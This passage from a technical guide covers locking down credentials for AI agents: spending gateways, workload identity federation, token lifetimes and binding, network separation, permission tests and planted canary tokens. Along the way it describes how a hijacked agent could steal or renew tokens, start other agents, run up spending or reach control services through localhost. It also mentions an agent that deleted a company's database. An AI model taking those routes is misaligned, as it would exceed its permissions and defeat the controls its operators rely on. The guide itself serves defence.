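8. When the session ends, the orchestration service tells the gateway to cancel the key.

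In code, leaving out error handling, steps 4 to 7 look like this:

```python
def model_call(key, request):
    session = sessions.find(digest(key))
    if session is None or session.expired:
        return refuse(401)
    if request.path != MODEL_CALL_PATH or request.model not in session.models:
        return refuse(403)
    if not session.within_rate():
        return refuse(429)

    price = PRICES[request.model]
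    most = (count_tokens(request) * price.input
            + request.max_output_tokens * price.output)
    if not session.reserve(most):      # one database transaction
        return refuse(402)

    reply = send_to_provider(request, provider_key())
    session.settle(reserved=most, actual=cost(reply.usage, price))
    record(session.id, request.model, reply.usage)
    return reply
```

The gateway's path check separates permission to call models from permission to start hosted agents, which Anthropic's API keys do not do. The gateway forwards only model calls, so a caller cannot start hosted agents through it, even if the provider key behind it allows that. Someone who steals that key from the gateway could still use it to start them.

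The reservation matters because a session may make several calls at once. Suppose a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (invented prices). A call with 20,000 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens could cost up to 10 cents for input and 10 cents for output, so the gateway reserves 20 cents. If the model writes only 800 tokens, the output costs 2 cents and the gateway returns 8 cents to the budget. Now suppose the session has 20 cents left and 13 agents, the most that the company's sub-agent limits allow. If all 13 make such a call at the same moment, the gateway reserves the 20 cents for one call and refuses the other 12. Without reservations, all 13 calls could pass the budget check and together cost up to $2.60.

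Operators need to maintain the price list and include any separate charges for extras such as web searches, or the gateway will undercount spending. If a reply never arrives, the gateway should leave the reservation in place, because the provider may have charged for the call.

In the example company, the harness runs on the server, so agent code never receives the session's gateway key. The key's limits still matter, because a hijacked agent can run up costs through the harness without stealing the key. If the harness runs in the sandbox, as when a company runs a whole coding agent in a container, agent code can read the key and call models directly, but only within the session's limits.

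### The example company's budget

The sub-agent example gave each session a $20 allowance. At 6,000 sessions a month, spending could reach $120,000, more than twice the provider key's $50,000 limit. For every session to be able to spend its full allowance, the allowance can't exceed $50,000 ÷ 6,000, or about $8.33. The company chooses $5, which each session shares with its sub-agents.

At that rate the sessions can spend at most $1,000 a day and $30,000 in a 30-day month. The company can therefore lower the limit on the provider key from $50,000 to, say, $35,000, which reduces what a thief could spend with the key itself. It also sets a daily budget for each application at the gateway: $600 for the bug fixer's 120 sessions, $300 for the documentation writer's 60, and $100 for the support tool's 20.

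| What an attacker controls | Most the attacker can spend with one shared key | Most the attacker can spend with a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The model credential for one session | $50,000 | $5 |
| The credentials for all six running sessions | $50,000 | $30 |
| The bug fixer's application token, for one day | $50,000 | $600 |
| The provider key | $50,000 | $35,000 |

The daily budget limits the third case. Without it, a thief with the bug fixer's token could keep starting sessions, and each would receive another $5. A thief who spends the day's $600 by noon can still stop the bug fixer's real work until the next day.

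A low cap also interrupts legitimate sessions. At the invented prices, a session whose calls cost 12 cents each reaches the cap after 41 calls. The orchestration service should pause such a session and let a person raise its limit, because ending the session outright may leave work half finished.

The provider's limit is the only one that still applies if someone takes the key out of the gateway, so the company should check that it actually blocks requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The administrator has to turn the hard limit on, and spending can slightly exceed it because OpenAI doesn't enforce it instantly. These controls have changed. In *15th May 2024*, Willison (2024) welcomed a project cap that rejected further requests, but users later complained in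 the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that the organisation-wide cap had become only an alert. AWS's *Feature support* lists spend limits as unavailable for Claude Platform on AWS and refers customers to Amazon's billing controls, so a gateway is more valuable there.

A company with a few applications and modest spending may not need a gateway. OpenAI applies a project's hard limit only to that project's traffic, so giving each application its own project and key would cap each one separately, with no extra software to run. One runaway session could still use up its application's monthly budget.

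### How workload identity federation works

The gateway still has to store a provider key that works until someone replaces it. Workload identity federation removes the need to store this key. Cloud platforms and automation services can give a program an identity token, a short signed statement that identifies it. The provider exchanges this token for a short-lived access token. Anthropic made the feature generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), and OpenAI offers its own version.

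An administrator sets up an issuer entry, a service account and a federation rule at Anthropic. The issuer entry specifies whose signatures Anthropic should trust, such as those of the company's Kubernetes cluster, which runs containers across many machines. The service account is the identity the program will use. The federation rule connects the two and defines which identity tokens qualify, which service account they map to, and the access token's scope and lifetime.

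Suppose that the example company runs its gateway on Kubernetes. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes fields that the company could fill in like this:

| Field in the rule | Value |
|---|---|
| `subject_prefix` | `system:serviceaccount:prod:model-gateway` |
| `audience` | A value the company uses only for Anthropic |
| Target | The service account `model-gateway` |
| `scope` | `workspace:inference` |
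| `token_lifetime_seconds` | 600 |

The exchange then takes four steps:

1. Kubernetes writes an identity token to a file that the gateway can read, and replaces it regularly.
2. The gateway's client library sends the token to Anthropic, along with the identifiers of the rule, the organisation and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the issuer's public keys and compares the token's contents with the named rule. If anything fails to match, the reply says only "Authentication failed", so that an outsider cannot work out the rule by trial and error. Administrators can see the actual reason in Anthropic's console.
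4. Anthropic returns an access token. The library uses it for model calls and begins trying to renew it two minutes before it expires.

On OpenAI's platform, an administrator registers an identity provider and then maps identity tokens with certain attributes to a service account. OpenAI issues an access token only if exactly one active mapping matches. If two match, it rejects the request instead of combining their permissions. A mapping can narrow what the token may do but can't add to the service account's permissions.

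### How long the access token lasts

Anthropic's rule for the lifetime depends on how much time the identity token has left. If *C* is the lifetime configured in the rule and *R* is the identity token's remaining life, both in seconds, the access token lasts

*L* = max(60, min(*C*, 2*R*))

If the configured lifetime is 3,600 seconds and the identity token has 600 seconds left, the access token lasts 1,200 seconds, because twice the identity token's remaining life is less than the configured lifetime. The access token outlives the identity token by 10 minutes.

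OpenAI's limits are stricter. According to its *Workload identity token exchange*, an access token lasts at most one hour and never outlives the identity token used to obtain it.

| Configured at Anthropic (*C*) | Remaining (*R*) | Anthropic's token lasts | OpenAI's token lasts at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 2,700 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 3,600 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 3,600 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

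With the default lifetime of 3,600 seconds, an access token can keep working for up to half an hour after the identity token expires, though Anthropic describes this excess as a small margin. The excess is greatest when the identity token has 1,800 seconds left at the time the access token is issued. A hijacked program may therefore still have model access after the company stops issuing it identity tokens. Setting the lifetime to 600 seconds reduces the maximum excess to five minutes.

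### Traps in federation

Anthropic's default scope, which its set-up wizard also fills in, is `workspace:developer`. It grants the same access as a workspace API key, so a company that accepts the default replaces a permanent key that can start agents with temporary tokens that can also start them. The company should choose `workspace:inference` instead, which covers only model calls. Anthropic offers no finer scopes, so a program that manages agent sessions still needs `workspace:developer`, which also grants access to files and model calls. At OpenAI, if the mapping lists no permissions, the access token gets everything the service account's roles allow, which is another reason to create the service account with the narrow role described above.

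Anthropic's libraries check the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` variable before they try federation, so if the company sets up federation but forgets to remove the variable, every request still uses the permanent key. The mistake is easy to miss because nothing fails. The command `ant auth status` shows which credential is in use. After confirming that federation works, the company should remove the variable wherever it is set and then delete the key. Setting the variable to an empty string is not enough, because the library may treat the empty value as the credential and fail.

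Defakto's *Tutorial*, a guide from a vendor of workload identities, warns that OpenAI's libraries also use a leftover `OPENAI_API_KEY` over federation. OpenAI's Codex instead uses federation over the key if either of its two federation variables is present.

The identity token is itself a bearer token, so agent code can perform the exchange if the operator mounts the token's file in the sandbox. The other values that the exchange requires are identifiers, and Anthropic describes the configuration file that holds them as safe to build into an image. Anthropic accepts each identity token only once if it carries a unique identifier, but an agent that reads a fresh token before the gateway does can still use it. The gateway's exchange would then fail with `jti_reused`, which could alert operators who monitor for that error. An ordinary restart can cause the same error, so operators may be tempted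 to turn off the single-use check, which removes the protection from every rule that uses the issuer.

Kubernetes gives containers an identity token by default. The example company should turn this off for agents' containers and give them a different Kubernetes account from the gateway's. The `audience` field in the company's rule adds protection, because a token that Kubernetes issued for another purpose will have a different audience.

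A rule can also be too broad. Companies often federate with GitHub Actions, whose identity tokens include the repository and branch names. A rule that accepts any branch of `example-co/billing` would accept the branches the bug fixer creates. If the bug fixer can also edit the files that define automated jobs, a hijacked agent could add a job that obtains an access token. The rule should accept only the main branch, where a person has to approve changes.

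Anthropic points out that a permanent cloud credential that can produce identity tokens undermines federation, because anyone who steals it can obtain new access tokens indefinitely.

A gateway can also accept identity tokens from its own callers. OpenRouter sells access to many providers' models, and its *Workload identity federation* describes access tokens that last at most 15 minutes and act as one of the customer's API keys. The customer then doesn't have to store a gateway key, but its prompts pass through one more company.

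### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway holds the credentials for every provider a company uses, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway and Python library for calling different providers' models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, uploaded on 24 March to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build system, and that the attackers then used a maintainer's PyPI account.

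The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) confirms the two versions and the theft of cloud, SSH and Kubernetes secrets. It adds that people noticed the attack because a bug in the malware launched processes endlessly and crashed machines.

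Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. They appeared at 10:39 UTC, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes and that they had been deleted by 16:00. NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. The maintainers advise that anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 without pinning the version may be affected, and that is the safer period to use. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) cites about 3.4 million downloads a day, though the number of affected systems is probably far smaller.

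LiteLLM reports that customers who ran its official Docker image were not affected, because the image pins the version of each package it depends on. Many of those at risk had installed the library as a dependency of other software, such as an agent framework, and may not have known they had it.

If the example company had run a compromised version in its gateway, separate keys would have limited the loss. A gateway on its own machine has no control-plane tokens or GitHub credentials to steal. An inference-only provider key would not have let the thieves start hosted agents or read stored files, and the provider's hard limit would have capped the bill at $35,000. With federation, the environment would have contained no permanent key. The malware searched for Kubernetes tokens, so it could still have taken the identity token, but that token would soon have expired.

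The separation would not have protected a provider key stored in the gateway's environment. The $5 caps would not have applied to that key, because the gateway enforces them and the thieves would have called the provider directly. If the company had installed LiteLLM as a library in the orchestration server, the malware could have reached everything the server holds, however carefully the company had divided its keys.

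The maintainers describe only the theft of credentials, but code inside a compromised gateway can also read every prompt and change every reply. The harness runs the tool calls in those replies, so an attacker who controls the gateway could direct all the company's agents without a control-plane token. The limits on what each sandbox can reach would still apply to those tool calls.

The company should therefore run the gateway under its own account on its own machine, pin the version of every package it installs, and wait before adopting new releases. It should also allow the gateway to connect only to the providers' servers and the company's own systems. That rule would probably have stopped the March malware from sending out what it found, since the malware used a domain that belonged to neither the providers nor the company.

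## Limiting when and where a stolen token works

If a thief copies one of the company's tokens, the token's scope limits what the thief can do with it. The company can also limit how long the copy works, which services accept it and which machines can use it.

### Database lookups and offline signatures

A server can check a token by looking it up in a database on every request, as the example company does with its stored hashes. Alternatively, the issuer can write the permissions and expiry time into the token and sign it. A server then verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

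Anthropic's products show how this choice affects revocation. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic checks on every request whether the customer has revoked the environment key, so a revoked key fails on the worker's next call. A customer's internal services verify Claude Code's session token offline. The token lasts four hours by default and eight at most. Anthropic publishes no revocation feed, so those services will accept the token until it expires, even if the session has ended. If an operator learns at 10:00 that both credentials have leaked, they can revoke the environment key within minutes, but a session token issued at 9:30 with the default lifetime will work until 13:30.

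| | Looked up on every request | Signed and verified offline |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation takes effect | On the next request | At expiry, unless services also check a list |
| Load | One database read per request | One signature check per request, and an occasional download of public keys |
| If the issuer is unreachable | Services cannot accept any token | Services keep working with the public keys they have |

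Offline verification is most useful to organisations with many services. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) explains that a server that can rely on the permissions in the token does not need its own copy of the access policies or a call to a central policy server. The example company would gain very little from it. If a session makes 300 tool calls, each with one request to fetch the call and another to return the result, 200 sessions produce 120,000 requests a day, or about 1.4 a second, which an ordinary database can easily handle.

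The company would not gain much reliability either. Its tokens and session records are in the same database, so however the control API checks tokens, it can do little when that database is down. By contrast, a customer's internal package server can keep accepting Anthropic's session tokens during an outage at Anthropic, though it needs Anthropic's current public keys. Anthropic changes its signing keys periodically and lets services cache the published set for five minutes. If a token's key is not in the cached set, the service should download the set again before refusing the token.

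Some designs fall between the two. A service can remember the result of each lookup for 30 seconds, which delays revocation by up to 30 seconds but reduces load and covers a brief outage. An issuer of signed tokens can publish a compact file listing each token's status, which services download every few minutes. *Token Status List* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), still a draft in April 2026, would standardise such a file.

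A Claude Code customer can also keep its own list of blocked session IDs, because every session token contains its session's ID. All the customer's internal services would have to check the list. The customer could remove an ID eight hours after the session's last renewal, since no token lasts longer than that.

### How long a stolen session token works

Suppose an attacker hijacks one of the company's 45-minute sessions unnoticed and copies its session token after 15 minutes. If the company uses ten-minute tokens, the service issues a new one at minutes 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the copied token has five minutes left. The attacker may have only that copy, or may have code in the sandbox that sends out each new token until the session ends.

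| Session token | Attacker has one copy | Attacker also gets each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, never deleted | No time limit | No time limit |
| Four hours, verified offline | 3 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Ten minutes, verified offline | 5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Ten minutes, looked up and deleted when the session ends | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| No expiry date, looked up and deleted when the session ends | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

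Permanent tokens also accumulate. By the earlier estimate of six hijacked sessions a month, attackers could hold 72 working tokens after a year.

Deleting the token when the session ends limits the stolen copy to 30 minutes of use, even without an expiry date, compared with nearly four hours for the token that services verify offline. Expiry adds protection when the attacker loses access to the sandbox early, or when a fault prevents the deletion.

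The risk from a token that stays valid for hours after its session ends depends on which services accept it. The company's orchestration service has no more tool calls for a session that has ended, so an old session token is almost useless there. An attacker could do more harm with a Claude Code session token if an internal service still accepted it for downloading source code.

Short token lifetimes do little to prevent damage that happens quickly. The bug fixer's application token can start 120 sessions at $5 each before it uses up its $600 daily budget. A thief could request all of them within ten minutes, and the agent that deleted the PocketOS database needed only one request. The company should therefore also limit how many sessions the token can start per hour. The bug fixer starts five an hour on average, so a limit of 20 leaves room for busy periods and caps what a thief could spend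 in that hour at $100.

### Renewal from inside the sandbox

When a token with a ten-minute lifetime is renewed, an attacker who keeps code running in the sandbox has a working token for 35 minutes instead of five, as the second column of times in the table shows. In Claude Code, Anthropic's runner obtains each new session token before the old one expires and pushes it into the session, so malicious code running there can get the new token just by waiting.

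Pushing new tokens into the sandbox from outside is safer than letting the sandbox exchange an old token for a new one. If the old token is enough to get a new one, a thief can copy it once to another machine and keep renewing it there. With pushed tokens, a thief who wants continued access must keep code in the sandbox and send each new token out, which the sandbox's network rules may block.

In the example company, the worker holds the worker key outside the container, so it can ask the service for each new session token and pass it in. The service must refuse once the session has ended:

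```python
def renew(session_id):
    with db.transaction():
        session = sessions.lock(session_id)
        if session.state != "running" or now() >= session.deadline:
            return None
        token = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)
        tokens.add(digest(token), session_id,
                   expires=min(now() + TEN_MINUTES, session.deadline))
    return token

def end_session(session_id):
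    with db.transaction():
        session = sessions.lock(session_id)
        session.state = "ended"
        tokens.delete_for(session_id)
```

Both functions lock the session's record, so the service cannot issue a new token while another request is ending the session. The deadline, perhaps three hours after the start, covers a session that never ends properly because its harness crashed. When an operator stops a hijacked agent, the service should also call `end_session` for that agent's sub-agents.

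If the company used signed tokens that services verified offline, `end_session` could stop renewal but could not cancel the last token, so the table includes an extra five minutes. A thief could also use a stolen session token to get a credential that outlasts the session, such as a password that works for a day. Anthropic advises that any such credential expire no later than the session token used to get it.

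OAuth programs often renew access with a refresh token, a longer-lived secret used only to obtain new access tokens. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect a stolen refresh token. The server replaces the refresh token each time a program uses it and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real program both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The server cannot tell which one it was, so it revokes the current refresh token and the real program has to be authorised again.

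This method would not protect a sandbox well. Malicious code there could copy each new access token without using the refresh token, so the server would never detect a conflict. The company should keep refresh tokens out of its containers.

### Audience checks

If the company's agents presented the same token to an internal package server and to the orchestration service, an attacker who took over the package server could use that token at the orchestration service to return false tool results for the agents' sessions. The company should issue a separate token for each service. Lodderstedt and colleagues require each server to check the token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for, on every request.

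The audience check does not protect a token sent to the wrong service. If a program mistakenly sends the package server a token meant for the orchestration service, whoever controls the package server can use it to access the orchestration service, because that service is the token's intended audience.

The audience of Claude Code's session token contains an environment ID, which does not distinguish one internal service from another. A compromised package server could therefore present the tokens it receives to a deployment service in the same network. A customer with sensitive services could run a small internal token service that exchanges the session token for separate tokens, each valid for one destination. The other services would accept only these separate tokens.

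*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) calls audience restriction "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. A program needs another token for each service it calls, which is a burden when there are hundreds. The example company has only a few services and knows all of them in advance, so the objection hardly applies.

### One DPoP request

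Fett and colleagues prefer sender-constrained tokens. A program that uses one must also prove that it has a particular private key, so a copy of the token is not enough. In their method, DPoP, the program signs a short statement with that key for each request.

Suppose the bug fixer's server is about to start a session. It has already created a key pair and proved to the orchestration service that it holds the private key, and the service has stored a hash of the public key with the bug fixer's token. The request then works as follows.

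**The application writes a proof.** The proof has a header and a body, shown here with the long values shortened:

```json
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "l8tF...", "y": "9VE4..."}
}
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://agents.example-co.internal/sessions",
  "iat": 1791385200,
  "ath": "fUHy..."
}
```

The header contains the public key. In the body, `jti` is a random identifier for this proof, `htm` and `htu` are the request's method and address, `iat` is the time, and `ath` is a hash of the token.

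**The application signs the proof and sends it with the token.** The token follows the word "DPoP" instead of "Bearer":

```http
POST /sessions HTTP/1.1
Host: agents.example-co.internal
Authorization: DPoP <token>
DPoP: <signed proof>
```

**The service checks the request.** It verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, then compares the method, address and token hash with the request it received. It refuses a proof that is more than a minute or so old or that reuses an earlier proof's identifier. It also compares the public key with the key hash stored with the token. Without this last comparison, a thief who has only the token could create a new pair of keys and sign a proof that passes the other checks.

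Someone who finds the token in a log therefore cannot use it. Finding the proof there too would help little, because the proof works for only one method and address, and the service has already seen its identifier. Fett and colleagues point out that servers behind one address may not share a record of identifiers. A thief could then replay a proof until it became too old.

DPoP does not sign the request's body. An attacker who can alter traffic in transit could keep the proof and change the new session's instructions, so the connection still needs HTTPS.

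The service must also reject the token if someone sends it as an ordinary bearer token. A server that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept it that way, so the company can't rely on the binding until it has updated every service that takes the token.

### Mutual TLS and the place of the private key

Mutual TLS similarly binds a token to a client's key, but does so through the encrypted connection. In ordinary HTTPS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, while in mutual TLS the client also has a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer stores a fingerprint of the client's public key with the token, and each service compares it with the key on the current connection. The application does not have to sign individual requests, but the company has to issue and renew certificates for its clients.

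Many services sit behind a reverse proxy, which ends the encrypted connection and forwards requests inside the company's network. The proxy then has to pass on the client's certificate details in a header. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the proxy must remove any such header that arrives from outside, or an attacker could forge one. DPoP avoids this problem because the proof passes through the proxy with the request, but the service has to know the address the client originally used.

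With either method, the protection depends on where the private key is:

| Location of the private key | Attacker on another machine | Malicious code in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A file in the sandbox | Succeeds after copying the token and the key | Succeeds |
| A security module or separate process that signs for the sandbox | Fails without help from code in the sandbox | Succeeds while the sandbox can request signatures |
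| The application's own server, which the sandbox cannot reach | Fails | Fails |

Code in the sandbox can misuse a key even if it cannot copy it. Fett and colleagues describe an attacker who asks the key's holder to sign proofs dated in the future, then uses them later from another machine. Their example is a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. To prevent this, the service can require each proof to include a recent random value that it issued, called a nonce. If the nonce changes every five minutes, stored proofs become useless within five minutes. Without nonces, they can work until the token expires, but no longer, because each proof contains the token's hash and nobody can prepare proofs for a token that does not exist yet.

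The example company should use sender-constrained tokens for its three applications first, because those tokens can start agents and the applications' private keys can stay on servers that run no agent code. Binding the session token would add little, since it already expires within ten minutes and malicious code in the container could use the key anyway. Binding the worker key to a private key on the worker machine would stop an outsider from using a copy, as long as containers on that machine can't read the private key or request signatures.

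Customers of hosted services have to accept the type of token the vendor offers. Anthropic says programs present Claude Code's session token like any bearer credential, so customers have to rely on its expiry time and on network limits.

### Network limits on the control API

A stolen control-plane token is useless to agent code that cannot connect to the control API. The company can arrange this by running separate listeners, each with its own network address and its own operations:

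| Listener | Who can connect | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The three applications, the dashboard and the administrator | Everything except the worker's and session's operations |
| Worker | The worker machines | Claim a queued session and renew its token |
| Tools | The containers | Fetch tool calls and return results |

The program behind the tools listener should not contain the code for creating sessions. If it contained that code and relied on scope checks, an agent with a stolen application token could use the listener to start more agents. If a separate program creates sessions, the agent cannot do this through the tools listener, whatever token it presents.

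The firewall should block all traffic from the containers by default, then allow the tools listener and the credential-injecting proxy. Anthropic leaves these outgoing rules to customers who run their own sandboxes. Three gaps are easy to miss:

- The control listener may have a public address as well as a private one. Blocking only the private address leaves the public one open.
- The proxy may be able to reach the control listener on the agent's behalf. Its rules should refuse the company's own control addresses.
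- Containers share a machine with the worker and often share its outgoing address. A rule that admits the machine to the worker listener may admit its containers too, so the machine's own firewall has to separate them.

The last gap also weakens a common precaution, accepting a token only from listed network addresses. The list stops a thief elsewhere on the internet, but not an agent that shares the application's outgoing address.

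**Services on a single machine.** Developers often run a small orchestration service on their own computer and have it listen only on localhost, the address a machine uses to connect to itself. Other machines can't connect to the service, but an agent on the same machine can, because localhost accepts connections from any local program, whichever account it runs under. The connection doesn't identify that account. Some developers also don't require a token because the service is "only local", which lets an agent start other agents without stealing one. A container normally has its own localhost, but it shares the host's if the operator gives it the host's network.

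A Unix socket is a better choice on one machine. It is a connection point that appears as a file, so the developer can put it in a directory that the agent's account cannot open. The server can also ask the kernel which account is calling:

```python
import socket, struct

def caller_uid(conn):
    size = struct.calcsize("iII")
    raw = conn.getsockopt(socket.SOL_SOCKET, socket.SO_PEERCRED, size)
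    pid, uid, gid = struct.unpack("iII", raw)
    return uid

conn, _ = control_socket.accept()
if caller_uid(conn) != APPLICATION_UID:
    conn.close()
```

On Linux, the kernel supplies the caller's account number, so the caller cannot invent one. But the check cannot distinguish between programs running under the same account, so it fails if the agent runs under the application's account. It also fails if an agent inherits a connection that the application opened, because the kernel recorded the account when the connection began. An operator should not mount the socket in a container, because without a separate mapping of user accounts, the container's administrator has the same account number as the host's.

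### The current OAuth advice and the drafts for agents

The guide by Lodderstedt and colleagues is the current security advice of the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards. RFC Editor's *BCP 240*, the official index entry for this advice, lists it as the only document. The main recommendations for tokens apply to the example company as follows:

| Recommendation | Strength | In the example company |
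|---|---|---|
| Bind access tokens to their sender with mutual TLS or DPoP | Should | Application tokens and the worker key |
| Restrict each token to one service, or a small set | Should | A separate audience for each internal service |
| Give each token only the permissions it needs | Should | The table of operations for each kind of token |
| Never store or send tokens in plaintext on the server's side | Must | Hashes in the database, no tokens in logs |
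| Bind or rotate refresh tokens held by programs that cannot keep a secret of their own | Must | No refresh tokens in containers |
| Let unused refresh tokens expire | Should | A time limit that the company chooses |

The word "should" permits exceptions for good reasons, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that a system's architecture or performance needs may prevent binding and audience restriction. Leaving a ten-minute session token unbound is defensible, but a permanent bearer token that can start agents is much harder to justify.

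*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a December 2025 draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, proposes additions to this advice to address threats that researchers have found since the earlier documents appeared.

OAuth 2.1 is not yet a standard. Hardt and colleagues published its sixteenth working-group revision on 3 September 2026, and the group plans to submit it for approval in December. OAuth 2.1 combines OAuth 2.0 with its later updates and removes features that the security guide found unsafe. A company can follow most of it now, because the guide, DPoP and mutual TLS for OAuth are already published.

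Work on agents is at an earlier stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Its authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. In September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft and replaced it with its own, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change a great deal.

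IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft began, argues that agents are workloads, meaning running programs that need their own identity. It also argues that the industry has the standards it needs but hasn't put them together, which it calls an "assembly gap". This is convincing for the credentials in an orchestration service, which already have suitable formats and bindings. But a workload identity shows only which program made a request. A hijacked agent keeps the same identity, so the receiving service has to limit what that identity may do.

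*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes giving every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. The platform signs a statement for the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token at the service it needs to use. The August 2026 version was an individual proposal that no working group had adopted.

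The same working group is also drafting a way for programs to authenticate each other with mutual TLS. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* dates the draft to May 2026. At the IETF's July meeting, participants were still asking whether the certificates should contain a domain name, according to the meeting notes. The example company can use mutual TLS between its own servers before this is settled, but it should keep the code that checks certificates easy to change.

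## Testing the separation and responding to a leak

Most of the company's layers of protection can fail without any visible fault. If a forgotten environment variable still holds a key, or a firewall rule misses a public address, every agent keeps working normally. The company has to test for such mistakes before it first launches agents, and again whenever it changes the container image, the server or the network rules.

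Anthropic publishes a test recipe for Claude Code's self-hosted environments. The recipe creates a fresh environment, starts a session on the new runner image, checks the agent's replies to two messages and deletes the environment. A customer can extend it by trying to create a session with the environment secret and then with an ordinary API key. Both attempts should fail. The recipe requires a login that can create sessions, and it runs on the same machine as the runner. The runner should therefore use a different account from the test script. Otherwise, the agent under test may be able to read that login.

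### What agent code can read

The tester runs the inventory inside a sandbox, under the account that agent code uses. This is safest in a copy of the deployment where each secret is replaced with a unique dummy value. The tester starts a normal session and looks for the dummy values where secrets usually become readable, such as environment variables, files, shared directories and the cloud's metadata service. Finding one shows which secret leaked, and the test report contains no real secrets.

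In the example company's containers, the tester should find only the session token and whatever identifies the sandbox to the credential-injecting proxy. Any other credential is a failure, unless the agent's ordinary tools already let it do everything that credential permits.

The tester should repeat the inventory after the session ends, because programs write files while they run. Anthropic warns that if a self-hosted worker exits without its normal clean-up, it leaves behind its copy of the session's memory store. If the next session uses the same file system, it may be able to read anything the previous agent saved there.

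### Sixty permission cases

The next test tries every kind of token on every operation. The company's table of operations has nine rows, but one covers both fetching tool calls and returning results, and another covers issuing tokens, revoking them and changing limits. That makes 12 operations, and five kinds of token give 60 cases. The server must refuse 45 of them:

| Token | Permitted | Refused |
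|---|---|---|
| Application | 5 | 7 |
| Worker | 1 | 11 |
| Session | 2 | 10 |
| Observer | 1 | 11 |
| Administrator | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 45 |

The test can be a short loop:

```python
for kind, operation in itertools.product(TOKEN_TYPES, OPERATIONS):
    data = fresh_test_data()
    before = data.snapshot()
    reply = send(operation, data.tokens[kind], data.own_target(kind))

    if operation in PERMITTED[kind]:
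        assert reply.status == 200, (kind, operation, reply.status)
    else:
        assert reply.status == 403, (kind, operation, reply.status)
        assert data.snapshot() == before, (kind, operation, "data changed")
```

Someone should write `PERMITTED` by hand from the table, because if the test read the server's own settings, a mistake there would also change the expected result and the test would still pass. Each new operation, including the token renewal that the worker gained later, adds five cases.

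The most obvious failure is a 200 response where the test expects 403. A server can also carry out a request and still return 403, so the code compares the data before and after. The server may return 401 because the test token has expired, or 400 because the request lacks a field, without checking the token's scope, so the loop accepts only 403 as a refusal. The 15 permitted cases include every operation at least once, which confirms that the requests are well formed.

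A firewall can hide a scope error in the same way, so this test has to run from a machine that can reach all three of the company's listeners. A shorter run from inside a container should then be unable to connect to the control listener at all, even with a valid application token.

**Permitted calls on someone else's session.** All 60 cases use objects that the token's holder is entitled to use, so they can't detect a token that also works on other objects. If someone issues the bug fixer's token without its limit, it passes all 12 of its cases but can also stop the support tool's sessions. Eight more cases detect this mistake, one for each permitted operation that the table restricts to particular objects: five for the application token, one for the worker key and two for the session token.

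The server should refuse the request in seven of the eight cases, such as when a request uses the bug fixer's token to stop one of the support tool's sessions, or uses a session token to return a result for a different session. In the eighth, the bug fixer requests a new session in the support tool's name, and the server should record the session under the bug fixer's name instead. Requests that list sessions return status 200 whether or not the list includes another service's sessions, so the test has to check the list itself. If the test data contains six sessions and four belong to the bug fixer, a reply to the bug fixer that lists all six is a failure.

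### Planted credentials

The company can also plant a honeytoken, or canary token, which is a marked credential that permits nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea and describes a later online service, Canarytokens, that supplies ready-made tokens.

The example company can issue a planted token for every session and place it in the container under the old name, `CONTROL_PLANE_TOKEN`. The server stores its hash with a mark:

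```python
def authenticate(presented):
    record = tokens.find(digest(presented))
    if record is not None and record.planted:
        raise_alarm(token_id=record.id, session=record.session_id)
        return None
    return record
```

Each session has its own planted token, so the alarm identifies which session the token came from. The containers cannot reach the control listener, so a check there alone would miss an agent that tries the token from inside its container. The tools listener and the proxy need the same check. The proxy has to make it before overwriting the authorisation header, because overwriting the header removes the planted token.

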